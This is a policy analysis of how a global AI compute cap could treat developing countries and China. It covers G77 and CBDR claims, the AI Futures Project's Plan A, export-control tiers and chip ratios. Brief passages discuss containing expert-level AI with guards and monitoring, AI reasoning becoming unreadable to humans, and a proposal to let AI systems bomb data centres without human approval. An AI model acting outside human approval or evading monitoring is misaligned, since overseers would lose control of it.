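The Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, usually speaks at the UN together with China. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered on 13 January at talks on AI governance, the group asked for finance, training and technology transfer so that developing countries could "establish and scale their own AI capabilities".

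Several governments say that access to foreign services is not enough. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN wants developing countries to be "not merely consumers" of AI. The Government of India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* describes a session at the country's February 2026 AI summit on how developing economies could help write safety standards instead of taking them from others. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "technological monopoly", according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for UN-guided AI to ensure global stability*. He also wanted a ban on military applications that lack meaningful human control.

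Countries discussed this again at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The co-chairs saw growing agreement on the need to build capacity, "not access alone", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The South Centre, a think tank that advises developing countries, argued in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) that access without the capability to use AI "does not amount to inclusion". Both statements count against MIRI's offer of access.

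Outside experts have suggested institutions to meet the demand. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose an access framework with regional centres, shared computing, multilingual data and a voluntary fund or credit scheme. They cite a finding that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, suggests a global AI hub modelled on the UN Climate Technology Centre and Network, which gives developing countries technical help. This proposal adopts climate policy's form of assistance but not its emission limits.

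### Governments that have invoked CBDR

Governments came closest to claiming common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) for AI on 17 December 2025, when the General Assembly finished a review of international digital policy. The adopted text included an AI fellowship for officials and AI research programmes. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted that the text did not mention CBDR, and Nigeria aligned itself with that statement. India called the omission a "dangerous precedent" that it would strongly oppose in future talks.

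Iraq and India were discussing digital development in general, and neither mentioned a limit on AI. They argued that CBDR would recognise differences in countries' resources and help close the digital divide. The G77 did not use the term in its statement on AI governance four weeks later. No government appears to have publicly invoked CBDR to claim a larger allowance under an AI cap, though India's warning suggests that it might if talks on a cap began.

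The United States rejected much milder proposals at the December meeting. Digital Watch reports that the US delegate dismissed the AI fellowship as more bureaucracy and listed the right to development among "divisive social themes".

Campaigners have gone further than governments. The Global Digital Justice Forum wants CBDR to be a "ground norm for international AI governance", and organised a session on the idea in Geneva on 9 July 2026, with a Brazilian trade diplomat on the panel. ITU's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026), which carries the organisers' description of the session, gives historical emissions and economic capability as the grounds for CBDR in climate policy. For digital policy, the organisers cite a history that has kept developing countries from taking part on equal terms. They concede that CBDR "may just be an analogy" for now, and ask what applying it to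 digital cooperation would mean.

### Building capacity and exceeding a limit

A government can want more chips, engineers and local models without wanting to exceed a safety limit. The campaigners who call for CBDR also want a worldwide moratorium on AI that puts human rights at high risk, including social scoring and autonomous weapons. Their statement, which CIPESA published in full, contains no exemption for developing countries. They would vary who pays for development but apply the same ban to everyone. Pakistan's position is similar, at least for military AI.

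Latecomers have much more reason to seek special terms under a limit on national chip stocks than under a uniform limit on training. Most countries could build data centres and train many models under a training limit, but a freeze on chip stocks would conflict directly with the G77's wish to scale up capacity.

Latecomers may also object to enforcement more than to the limit itself. The brief from T20 Brasil would forbid governments to monitor or shut down chips remotely without international consensus, on the grounds that such powers violate sovereignty and push each country to build a separate computing industry. The brief would allow remote controls by mutual agreement for narrow, high-risk activities such as autonomous weapons. A latecomer could therefore accept the ceiling in MIRI's draft but reject the council's power to disable its chips.

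The public record is weak evidence of how governments would bargain. They have not negotiated over a binding limit on frontier AI, so none has had reason to ask for an exemption. A state that hoped to lead would also gain little by announcing that it wanted to exceed a safety limit. China's consistent emphasis on equal rights could reflect a desire either to catch up or to lead.

### China's place in the classification

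China calls itself a developing country but has the world's second-largest stock of AI chips. Whether it counts as a latecomer or a leader depends on which moral ground for lighter duties is used. The table applies each ground to the AI figures already given, and the classifications are inferences.

| Ground | A possible measure | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the danger | Advanced models trained or openly released | With the leaders |
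| Ability to pay | National chips, expertise and investment | Far behind the United States, ahead of almost everyone else |
| Need | People without basic computing power | Weak claim to outside help |
| Equal shares | H100-equivalents per thousand people | Latecomer, with 1.2 against a world average of 2.1 |

Equal shares give China its strongest claim to grow. But it already has about two and a half times as many chips per person as the rest of the world, excluding the United States. It also has the factories, power supply and engineers to use an allowance quickly, while many poorer states would leave theirs unused. Campaigners make this argument on behalf of poor countries, but in practice it could most help China, the latecomer nearest the frontier.

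Other observers often place China with the powerful. In their joint statement, the campaigners complain of domination by "US and Chinese transnational corporations". Cai and Guan, who work at a Chinese university, list China with the United States and the European Union as technologically advanced actors. They sort Global South countries into four types, with examples such as the African Union's members, the ASEAN states, India and Brazil, and the Pacific islands.

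Their recommendation of phased governance applies to "capacity-constrained countries". It would suit a small state that cannot yet test models or supervise what its government buys. It is closer to the Montreal Protocol's later deadlines than to a right to train larger models. China, which already tests models and regulates AI services, would have little claim to such a delay.

Negotiators could use a different test for each benefit instead of a single list. Income could determine who receives money, institutional capacity who gets more time to set up inspections, and chips per person whose stock may grow. A separate test of how close a country is to the frontier would stop it from using a low number of chips per person to justify advanced training. China would then receive little aid and no extra training rights, but it might still be able to add chips.

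In September 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced that the country would not seek new special treatment in World Trade Organization negotiations, though it would still call itself a developing country. China could do the same under an AI cap, accepting the leaders' duties while keeping the developing-country label and its solidarity with the G77.

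## The case for a shared ceiling that latecomers may reach

There are reasons besides fairness to let latecomers catch up. A country far ahead in AI could dominate the others, and a close race gives every developer a reason to skimp on safety. The most detailed plan to narrow the gap on these grounds is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. It is a year-by-year scenario, with technical supplements, of how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

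Plan A is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster still. In the scenario, this would produce superintelligence in 2030 if governments did nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan, described its four principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*: governments should buy time, make AI research public, spread AI among many companies and countries, and make progress reversible in case the agreement fails. His group puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

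### From declared chips to a capability ceiling

Plan A begins with the United States and China taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also locate existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes this stage in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Plan A estimates that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, because few factories make them and most are in very large data centres. Engineers would need another year or two to finish the monitoring equipment. According to 80,000 Hours, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and monitoring would then add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

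In the scenario, governments stop all new training for about six months in 2029 while they negotiate the rules, though people can still use existing models. Scher and colleagues would keep roughly the same halt in place for decades.

Training then resumes under a rule called total research transparency. Companies serve customers from one set of data centres and do research in another. Almost everything that happens in the research centres becomes public, including code, training methods and experimental results, but the models' weights stay inside. Anyone can buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models.

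The two countries also set a ceiling on capability and raise it at the same time and rate. Each government regulates its own companies and can see what the other's companies are doing. A company in any participating country may train models up to the ceiling, and people everywhere can use them.

In the story, governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, once AI matches the best human experts in nearly every field. Researchers then use large numbers of these systems, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. They succeed, and around 2040 governments give AI systems the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo says the pause could continue indefinitely if the researchers did not succeed.

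During the pause, AI systems stop getting smarter, but companies can keep running more copies of them. The authors expect those copies, together with robots, to make economies grow so fast that governments agree to limit growth to about one doubling a year. They do this with tradable permits for adding computing power or robots. Alexander gives the reason for a common limit. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, their relative size would change in ten years by a factor of

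(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9

The United States could then overwhelm China even though both countries had equally capable models. A ceiling on capability therefore keeps countries level only if quantity is also limited.

### How shared methods close the gap

Kokotajlo says that the plan needs no separate programme to help latecomers, because slower progress and public research will "naturally" let them catch up. The formula for the length of a training run shows how public research helps. Suppose a leader needs 20 days to train a model at the ceiling. A latecomer with a tenth as many chips needs 200 days if it uses the same methods. If its methods are a year out of date, and the computing power needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, it needs 600 days. Publishing the leader's methods therefore saves the latecomer 400 days with no extra chips.

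The ceiling is just as important. Without it, the leader could spend those 200 days training a better model, and the latecomer would still be behind at the end of them.

The authors guess very roughly that about 67 per cent of progress in AI algorithms would leak out of the research centres under total transparency, and about 14 per cent if researchers had to live inside sealed sites. The authors prefer openness mainly because outside experts could check the companies' safety claims, but they also expect it to reduce racing. For example, a company might find a training method that made its AI more efficient but its reasoning unreadable to humans. Today, it could gain an advantage by using the method secretly. If its competitors would see the method at once, it would have less reason to look for it.

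The authors also have political reasons for wanting several companies in several countries to reach the ceiling. If only one to three companies had the best AI, they could take over much of the world's paid work and choose the systems' values in private. Kokotajlo also worries about how other nuclear powers would react. Russia's government, for example, might fear that American AI was about to find a defence against its missiles. If several countries had similar systems, each would have less reason to fear sudden defeat.

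Two parts of Plan A work against latecomers. First, governments try to get most progress from larger training runs rather than better algorithms, because ideas are harder to contain than chips. Large runs are easiest for countries with the most chips, so until the ceiling stops rising, the leaders would tend to reach each new level first. Second, the plan bans releasing the weights of advanced models, which latecomers can now often download. Latecomers could read how to build a frontier model, but they would have to train their own or use someone else's as a service. One of the authors has said that the plan would still work without this ban. Dropping it would help countries with few chips more than any other change, but it would also make the models easier to misuse.

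### How countries would divide the computing power

Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a draft of the scenario, gives the clearest figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. He lists each country's share of the world's computing power before the agreement and in 2040. Since the plan puts American data centres abroad, the shares are presumably based on who controls the chips rather than where they are. The last two columns of the table use 2026 populations.

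| | Share before the agreement | Share in 2040 | Share of population | US computing power per person as a multiple of this group's, before and in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 4.2% | 1 and 1 |
| China | 8% | 20% | 17.0% | 40 and 7 |
| All others | 12% | 45% | 78.8% | 125 and 15 |

National shares move much closer together but do not become equal per person. China's share ends up above its share of world population, which could not happen under contraction and convergence. The American lead over China falls from 10 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. To narrow the gap that much in ten years, China's stock would have to grow about 19 per cent faster than America's every year. The plan does not appear to contain a formula that produces these shares or a date by which they should be equal. A latecomer could not hold anyone to the shares, because they are only outcomes in a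 story.

No country has to cut its computing power, either. Using the paper's estimates, Davidson calculates that world computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The American stock would therefore grow more than 4,000-fold even as its share fell by more than half. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 290 times what the whole world has in 2026. This is much easier politically than convergence under a fixed total, under which the United States would have to give up 94 per cent of its chips. But it freezes only capability, and only from the mid-2030s.

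In the scenario, a permit for one robot costs around $200,000 in 2032, and governments distribute the income to their citizens as a dividend. Each country's income would depend on its cap, and most of the money would presumably stay in the countries with the most machines. Joel Christoph's proposed auction would instead send money to poorer countries.

States other than the United States and China would have little formal say. Alexander describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who accept the rules in return for AI access, data centres on their territory and a share of future wealth. He adds that including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. India or Brazil would get more computing power than under MIRI's draft, but no more control over the rules. They would have to bargain later over the size of their share of the wealth.

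### Why China might sign

The authors assume that the American government behaves wisely in their scenario, but they try to make every other government act in its own interest. They think China would sign because it is losing. In 2029 of the scenario, the United States has better models and far more chips, so its lead will keep growing. Alexander writes of the Chinese that "an enforced tie would be in their favor". Chinese leaders would also share the American worries about losing control of AI and social upheaval.

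The United States would be giving up a lead, so it needs a different reason to agree. In the scenario, its government realises that it can't regulate its own companies strictly while China is racing, and concludes that a tie is safer than a race it might win. The authors expect the leading AI companies and much of the executive branch to object, since publishing the companies' methods would destroy their main commercial advantage. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese developers learn a great deal from American ones, so slowing the United States would slow China too.

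In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn doubts that China would see itself as the loser. 1a3orn puts the American lead at about eight months and lists industries in which China is ahead, including batteries, electricity, industrial robots and older types of computer chip. If Chinese leaders expect to close the gap, or don't believe that a few months could be decisive, they would have little reason to accept one of the most intrusive agreements in history.

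One of the scenario's authors conceded that this would significantly weaken the argument for China to sign, but said it would make the United States more likely to want a deal. In general, the side that is falling behind has more reason to sign. The author's answer is good if both governments agree about who is falling behind, but if each expects to win, neither wants a tie. The evidence from 2026 could support either side's optimism, since China has nearly caught up in models while its share of the world's chips has shrunk.

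### Why the authors prefer this to a long halt

The scenario includes a long halt, called Plan S, as an alternative. Alexander gives four reasons for not choosing it. First, arms control agreements tend to collapse. The START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, a small share of the world's chips would remain outside the inspected sites, and by the scenario's calculations a hidden project would need more than a decade to become decisive. Third, better chips and algorithms will eventually make dangerous training possible on ordinary research hardware, which no treaty could supervise. Fourth, a long delay leaves the world exposed to pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers that AI might help prevent.

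All four are reasons to use the time well before the agreement weakens. Plan A would do that by building expert-level AI and using it to work on alignment. A halt at today's level would leave that work mostly to humans, and Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could finish it in ten years.

But expert-level systems might be dangerous. The plan's safety case assumes that guards, monitoring and secure buildings can contain AI as capable as the best human experts, and a failure there would be far worse than a failure with today's models. The authors consider the choice close. One of them wrote in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Plan S becomes more attractive the longer one expects a treaty to last, and the less one expects stronger AI to help with safety research.

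A halt in 2029 would leave most countries well behind the leaders in both chips and methods. Plan A would give them several more years to catch up before capability stops rising.

### Who decides what to ban

1a3orn's main objection is that the plan explains how governments would watch and punish each other but not how they would settle disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. This would be valuable but would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American ones want to ban it. The two presidents shout and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. More generally, governments ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout".

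States usually sign treaties to replace this kind of contest with a procedure, as they did with the World Trade Organization's dispute system. 1a3orn argues that leaders would hesitate to give power over their economy to a rival without knowing how the two sides would settle disputes. The missing procedure may also be hard to add, because China would not accept a rule that gave the United States the deciding vote, and neither would want other countries to break ties.

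One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, open research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present race. 1a3orn answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing.

The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund offers a partial solution, a double majority that protects both groups of countries. A similar rule in Plan A could require a new training method to win approval from both the United States and China, and perhaps from a majority of other members. Without that approval, the method would stay banned. In the scenario's example, the Chinese company seems free to continue until both presidents agree to stop it, so a deadlock would favour the riskier outcome. None of the plan's authors has proposed this rule, and China might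 see it as a way for the United States to block Chinese discoveries.

### More data centres under an agreement that may fail

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that keeps a fire outside its gates while filling its streets with dry wood. The agreement holds back algorithms but lets computing power grow. If it collapsed, the race would resume with far more chips. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If computing power has grown by a factor k, then

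speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ k)

After the first hundredfold increase, in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster. By 2040, after a 10,000-fold increase, it would be about 600 times faster. A process that would have taken a year without the agreement would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Governments would have almost no time to react, and each would be tempted to start first. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to try.

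How bad this is depends on the danger without a treaty. Davidson notes that someone who already expects an intelligence explosion to kill everyone loses little if it happens faster. But for someone who thinks a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent an explosion, and puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent, the plan could make matters much worse. However, Davidson's figures leave out what researchers should learn about alignment between 2030 and 2033 or 2040, which might give a faster explosion a safer starting point.

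Kokotajlo raises the same problem and proposes making the growth reversible, through an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. If the agreement failed, each side would destroy the other's new data centres. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. Each side's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep working. Both countries would keep stocks equal to what they had before the agreement, in storage that the other side could not destroy.

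Davidson doubts that governments could detect a violation and act on it within days, but he worries most that they would choose not to act. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation, whereas this plan needs a government to attack knowing that retaliation will destroy its own data centres, and the chip factories and robots that by then make up most of its economy. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman adds that a rival may be tempted to seize or sabotage assets left deliberately exposed, or may destroy them in response to a false alarm. He also objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations when they are sovereign states.

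A catch-up allowance could weaken the threat that enforces the cap, because the country that gained most from catching up would lose most by carrying it out. In 2040 China has more than half as much computing power as the United States. If both sides carried out the threat, they would return to their old stocks of computing power, and China would have a tenth as much as the United States. An American government might therefore doubt that China would punish a violation. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm much more dangerous.

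Davidson's main alternative is to ban new chips and factories, and let capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Governments could allow more hardware later if they needed it, but would find it very hard to destroy hardware their economies relied on. The drawback is that algorithms spread easily and may produce systems whose reasoning humans can't read. He isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start with the one that is easier to reverse.

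Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, accepts in a supplement that building more data centres is wise only if rapid growth has large benefits and if both monitoring and the threat of destruction are reliable. The group behind the plan has also invited others to work out a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which it concedes would be easier to enforce.

If hardware were limited, latecomers could still use published methods to reach the capability ceiling, but the United States would keep about 80 per cent of the world's computing power unless it gave some up. China could have equally good models but run only a tenth as many copies. Plan A avoids a dispute over existing chips by letting the total grow, while Davidson's alternative would revive the dispute.

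Davidson also worries that Plan A would strengthen China by giving it the best algorithms, probably the best chip technology, and a much larger share of computing power. Destroying the new data centres would take back only the computing power, since Chinese engineers would still know the published research. If the agreement then failed, China would be better placed to win the race than it is today, and he fears that a Chinese victory would probably end in a global dictatorship. He considers this objection far from decisive, because he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of losing control of AI by much more than it would raise the risk of dictatorship, but he would like a version that does more to preserve the present balance of power.

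## The case for keeping the existing lead

Some analysts would deny China any catch-up allowance because they do not trust its government with AI as powerful as America's. Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese companies, makes the case in *2028* (2026) by describing two futures, one in which the United States has a large lead and one in which China has nearly caught up. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue similarly in *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, and want democracies to host most of the world's AI data centres. Neither paper discusses an international cap, so applying their arguments to one is an inference.

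### How chips lead to influence over the rules

Both papers start from the American lead in computing power. Anthropic says Chinese developers have plenty of talent, data and electricity but too few chips. It argues that better algorithms cannot make up for the shortage, because researchers need chips to test new ideas. A company with more computing power can run more experiments and find more improvements, which give it better AI to help with the next round of research.

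Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, data centres rented in other countries, and distillation (training a model on another model's answers). It accuses Chinese developers of collecting those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If the US government and its allies closed these routes, Anthropic thinks American models could be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028, about three times the present gap.

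Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a government with data centres on its territory can tax and regulate them and control who uses them. Countries that are home to the best developers have the first claim on setting international rules, but countries that host data centres also get a say over safety tests and permitted uses. They compare such hosts to members of the oil cartel OPEC. Even a country or bloc with a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could hurt others by withholding it.

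### Why it matters who leads

Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic fears that AI could do that work instead. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that such governments also depend on skilled workers, who may demand political rights, and on armies, which may turn against them. If AI removes these checks, the same model is more dangerous under a dictatorship's control than under a democracy's, so equal capability does not make the world safer.

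They also expect more accidents under authoritarian rule, because officials suppress dissent and hide failures, as Soviet officials did before Chernobyl. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence about Chinese companies' safeguards in 2025, but weaker evidence about how China would behave under a treaty that let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

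A lead could also buy time for caution. Suppose a leader is L months ahead and pauses for d months while its rival continues at the same pace. The remaining lead is

L − d

If the United States paused for six months with today's lead of four to nine months, it would end up between two months behind and three months ahead. With a lead of 12 to 24 months, it would still be six to 18 months ahead. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, and the paper does not describe American developers slowing down.

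Finally, Anthropic argues that safety talks with China have the best prospects when the United States has a large advantage. A long lead might let the United States offer and threaten more, but also reduce its need for an agreement. In Plan A, the American government seeks a deal because Chinese competition stops it from regulating its own companies strictly.

Other countries would also have to trust the leader. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that allies' worries about American reliability are understandable and accept that AI could weaken democratic accountability. A freeze might last for decades, so the argument requires confidence in future American governments. *Silent Saboteurs*, a 2025 analysis by the American research firm Rhodium Group, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have a business interest in controls that hold back cheaper Chinese rivals. That interest is a reason to check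 Anthropic's evidence, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### What the argument implies for a cap

For supporters of the American lead, contraction and convergence would be worse than a tie with China. China has four times as many people as the United States, so equal shares per person would turn an American lead of at least 7 to 1 in computing power into a Chinese lead of 4 to 1. A freeze on national chip stocks would suit these supporters much better. They would also prefer it to a capability freeze, which would fix the American lead at a few months.

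The argument does not count against every latecomer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies, including some with few AI chips, to build data centres faster. They modelled the returns on a data centre in ten countries, excluding China, and ranked India fifth. If India completed projects a year sooner, it would rank second, ahead of the United States. A cap based on this view could let India grow while holding China at its current level. It would sort countries by their political systems and alliances, whereas the climate treaties sorted them mainly by wealth and emissions.

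### The Diffusion rule's three tiers

The United States has already written a rule that allocates computing power by political trust. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion rule, which covered exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the rule's three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Chips they could import | Chance of a larger allowance |
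|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national ceiling | Not needed |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Poland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia | 49,901 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027 | Yes, but no promotion to the top tier |
| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Almost none | None |

A middle-tier country that used up its ceiling in 2025 would have had to wait until after 2027 to import more, apart from small orders. It could double the ceiling by giving the US government certain assurances, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Companies based in the middle tier could also apply for separate permits, whose limit rose to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, if they met strict security requirements and showed that they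 were cutting ties to Chinese suppliers.

The rule also required American companies that wanted general permission to build abroad to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and at least three quarters there and in top-tier countries combined. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country.

Because the ceiling was the same for every country, it allowed the fewest chips per person in large countries. Singapore could have imported about eight H100-equivalents per thousand people and India 0.03. Giving everyone in India basic use of a good existing model would take roughly 109,000 H100s on the assumptions used earlier, slightly more than even the doubled ceiling would have allowed. American companies could have made up the difference by building data centres in India, but India would then have depended on them.

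CSIS reports that the aim was to keep the middle tier at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule put at 10²⁶ FLOP. The ceiling of 49,901 H100s would not have done this alone at first, since by the formula for the length of a training run, that many chips working as one cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. But world computing power has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, so a fixed ceiling's share of it falls by about nine tenths in two years.

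The ceilings never took effect. The Trump administration told officials not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that controls exports, formally removed most of the rule in November 2026.

The Diffusion rule reversed the climate pattern, in which Kyoto's binding targets fell on the richer countries. It set no national ceiling for the United States and its closest allies, but it did for most countries behind them. Neither system had a rule for moving countries between groups as their circumstances changed. South Korea could grow rich and stay free of Kyoto's targets, while India could have met every American security requirement and remained in the middle tier. The climate treaties bound only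 countries that had agreed to them, whereas the United States imposed its export rule on others.

### Chip sales to China in 2026

American policy towards China has both loosened and tightened this year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and a laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export.

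On paper, this was close to a catch-up allowance. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated that it could permit the sale of as many as two million H200s. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so two million would have more than doubled China's estimated stock of 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

In July, the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The Chinese government was limiting purchases too. James reported in August that it had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. By 18 November, Nvidia had stopped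 selling AI chips to China despite American approval (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

The next day a new American rule took effect, aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives a threshold that converts to about 760 H100s. A company renting that many would need about 160 days for a training run the size of Kimi K2 Thinking's. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though it exempts American companies' operations there. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using remote access to get round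 existing restrictions.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would replace limits on each product with a target ratio between the two countries' total computing power. They suggest 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on competition with China, wants sales to stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1. If the United States holds L, China holds l and the target ratio is R, then

permitted sales = L ÷ R − l

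With L at 12.3 million and R at 10, China could hold 1.23 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate counting chips by location is that China already has 1.7 million, in which case sales would stop. The estimate counting them by ownership is about 0.9 million, in which case China could buy about 330,000 more.

China's stock could grow under such a rule, but only as fast as the United States' stock, and it would never get closer than the target ratio. If both countries froze their stocks, China's allowance would also stop growing.

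### Whether the limits push China to build its own chips

Critics of the controls argue that they encourage the excluded country to make what it cannot buy. Rhodium Group describes how SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, kept producing AI chips on older equipment that foreign engineers were still servicing. SMIC had reportedly doubled the share of usable chips on its Huawei production line from 20 to 40 per cent in a year. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to respond similarly to the Diffusion rule, by combining cheaper chips of their own with open Chinese models. This would leave them behind the best American systems but less dependent on the United States.

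Anthropic replies that China began its main chip programmes years before the controls, so it would be pursuing self-sufficiency anyway. Anthropic also points to forecasts that Huawei, which already produces only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, will fall further behind. The evidence so far favours Anthropic on quantity.

The events of 2026 also suggest that selling more chips would not end China's programme. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, reported that analysts thought the Chinese government was allowing some H200 purchases to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training while still pursuing self-sufficiency. The controls may still have done harm by convincing Chinese leaders that they could no longer rely on American suppliers, and relaxing the controls might not change their minds.

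### Whether seeking a lead speeds up the race

Anthropic and Phillips-Robins et al. both argue that a close race tempts developers to cut corners. But trying to pull ahead can also speed up the race. If Chinese leaders believe the United States is about to gain a decisive advantage, they have more reason to spend heavily, steal models and skip safety tests. Anthropic tells American policymakers that their chance to secure a lead may not last long, and a Chinese official could read the same forecast as a reason to hurry.

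Phillips-Robins and colleagues answer that democracies need a change in relative progress, not a faster build-up overall, and need to stay ahead without having a monopoly. Export controls fit this aim because they can slow China without speeding up American companies. Other parts of the programme fit less well. Anthropic wants democracies to adopt AI faster and American companies to export more of it, which would bring in money for larger models.

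### What a lead-preserving cap would offer others

A cap designed to protect the American lead would also need other countries' consent. CSIS warned that even countries with no realistic chance of leading in AI would resent being told they may not try. It recommended clear graduation requirements, including an intermediate tier with higher ceilings for countries that enforced export controls more strictly. Rhodium Group expected diplomatic resistance to rationing if governments came to see access to computing power as a universal right.

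Supporters of the lead have a good offer for friendly countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose giving them investment, tax revenue and a part in setting the rules. Anthropic expects the leverage from a large American lead to help the United States win Chinese cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition, but it does not say what China would receive in return.

A freeze would still require China to accept permanent second place. China might agree if it expected to fall further behind without one. But then the American lead would be growing anyway, and an American government that cared mainly about the lead would have little reason to offer a freeze. It would do so only if it feared its own AI systems as well as China's.

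## Whether catch-up growth fits the safety reason for a freeze

Whether latecomers can grow safely under a freeze depends on what makes advanced AI dangerous. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever country emits it, so climate negotiators could move allowances between countries without making the climate worse. The danger from AI may also depend on how capable the most advanced system anywhere is, how many countries have such systems, how quickly one of them could break the agreement, or how far ahead one country is. The calculations below use invented probabilities to illustrate each case.

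### A danger that grows with the world total

Suppose that every chip carries the same small risk, perhaps because criminals could misuse any copy of a model running on it. The yearly risk to the world is then

risk = k × B

where k is the risk per chip and B is the world's stock. If today's 17.1 million H100-equivalents produce a risk of 1 per cent a year, moving five million of them from the United States to latecomers leaves the risk at 1 per cent. Contraction and convergence is safe by design in this case, because national shares always add up to the agreed total. Growth for latecomers without cuts by leaders would add risk. If every country except the United States doubled its stock, the world total would rise to 21.9 million and the risk to about 1.3 per cent.

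Chips may also be riskier in some countries than in others. If the new owners had weaker safeguards that made the five million chips one and a half times as risky, the world's risk would rise to about 1.15 per cent. Officials could correct for this by counting those chips at a higher rate, as with the risk weights in Joel Christoph's permits.

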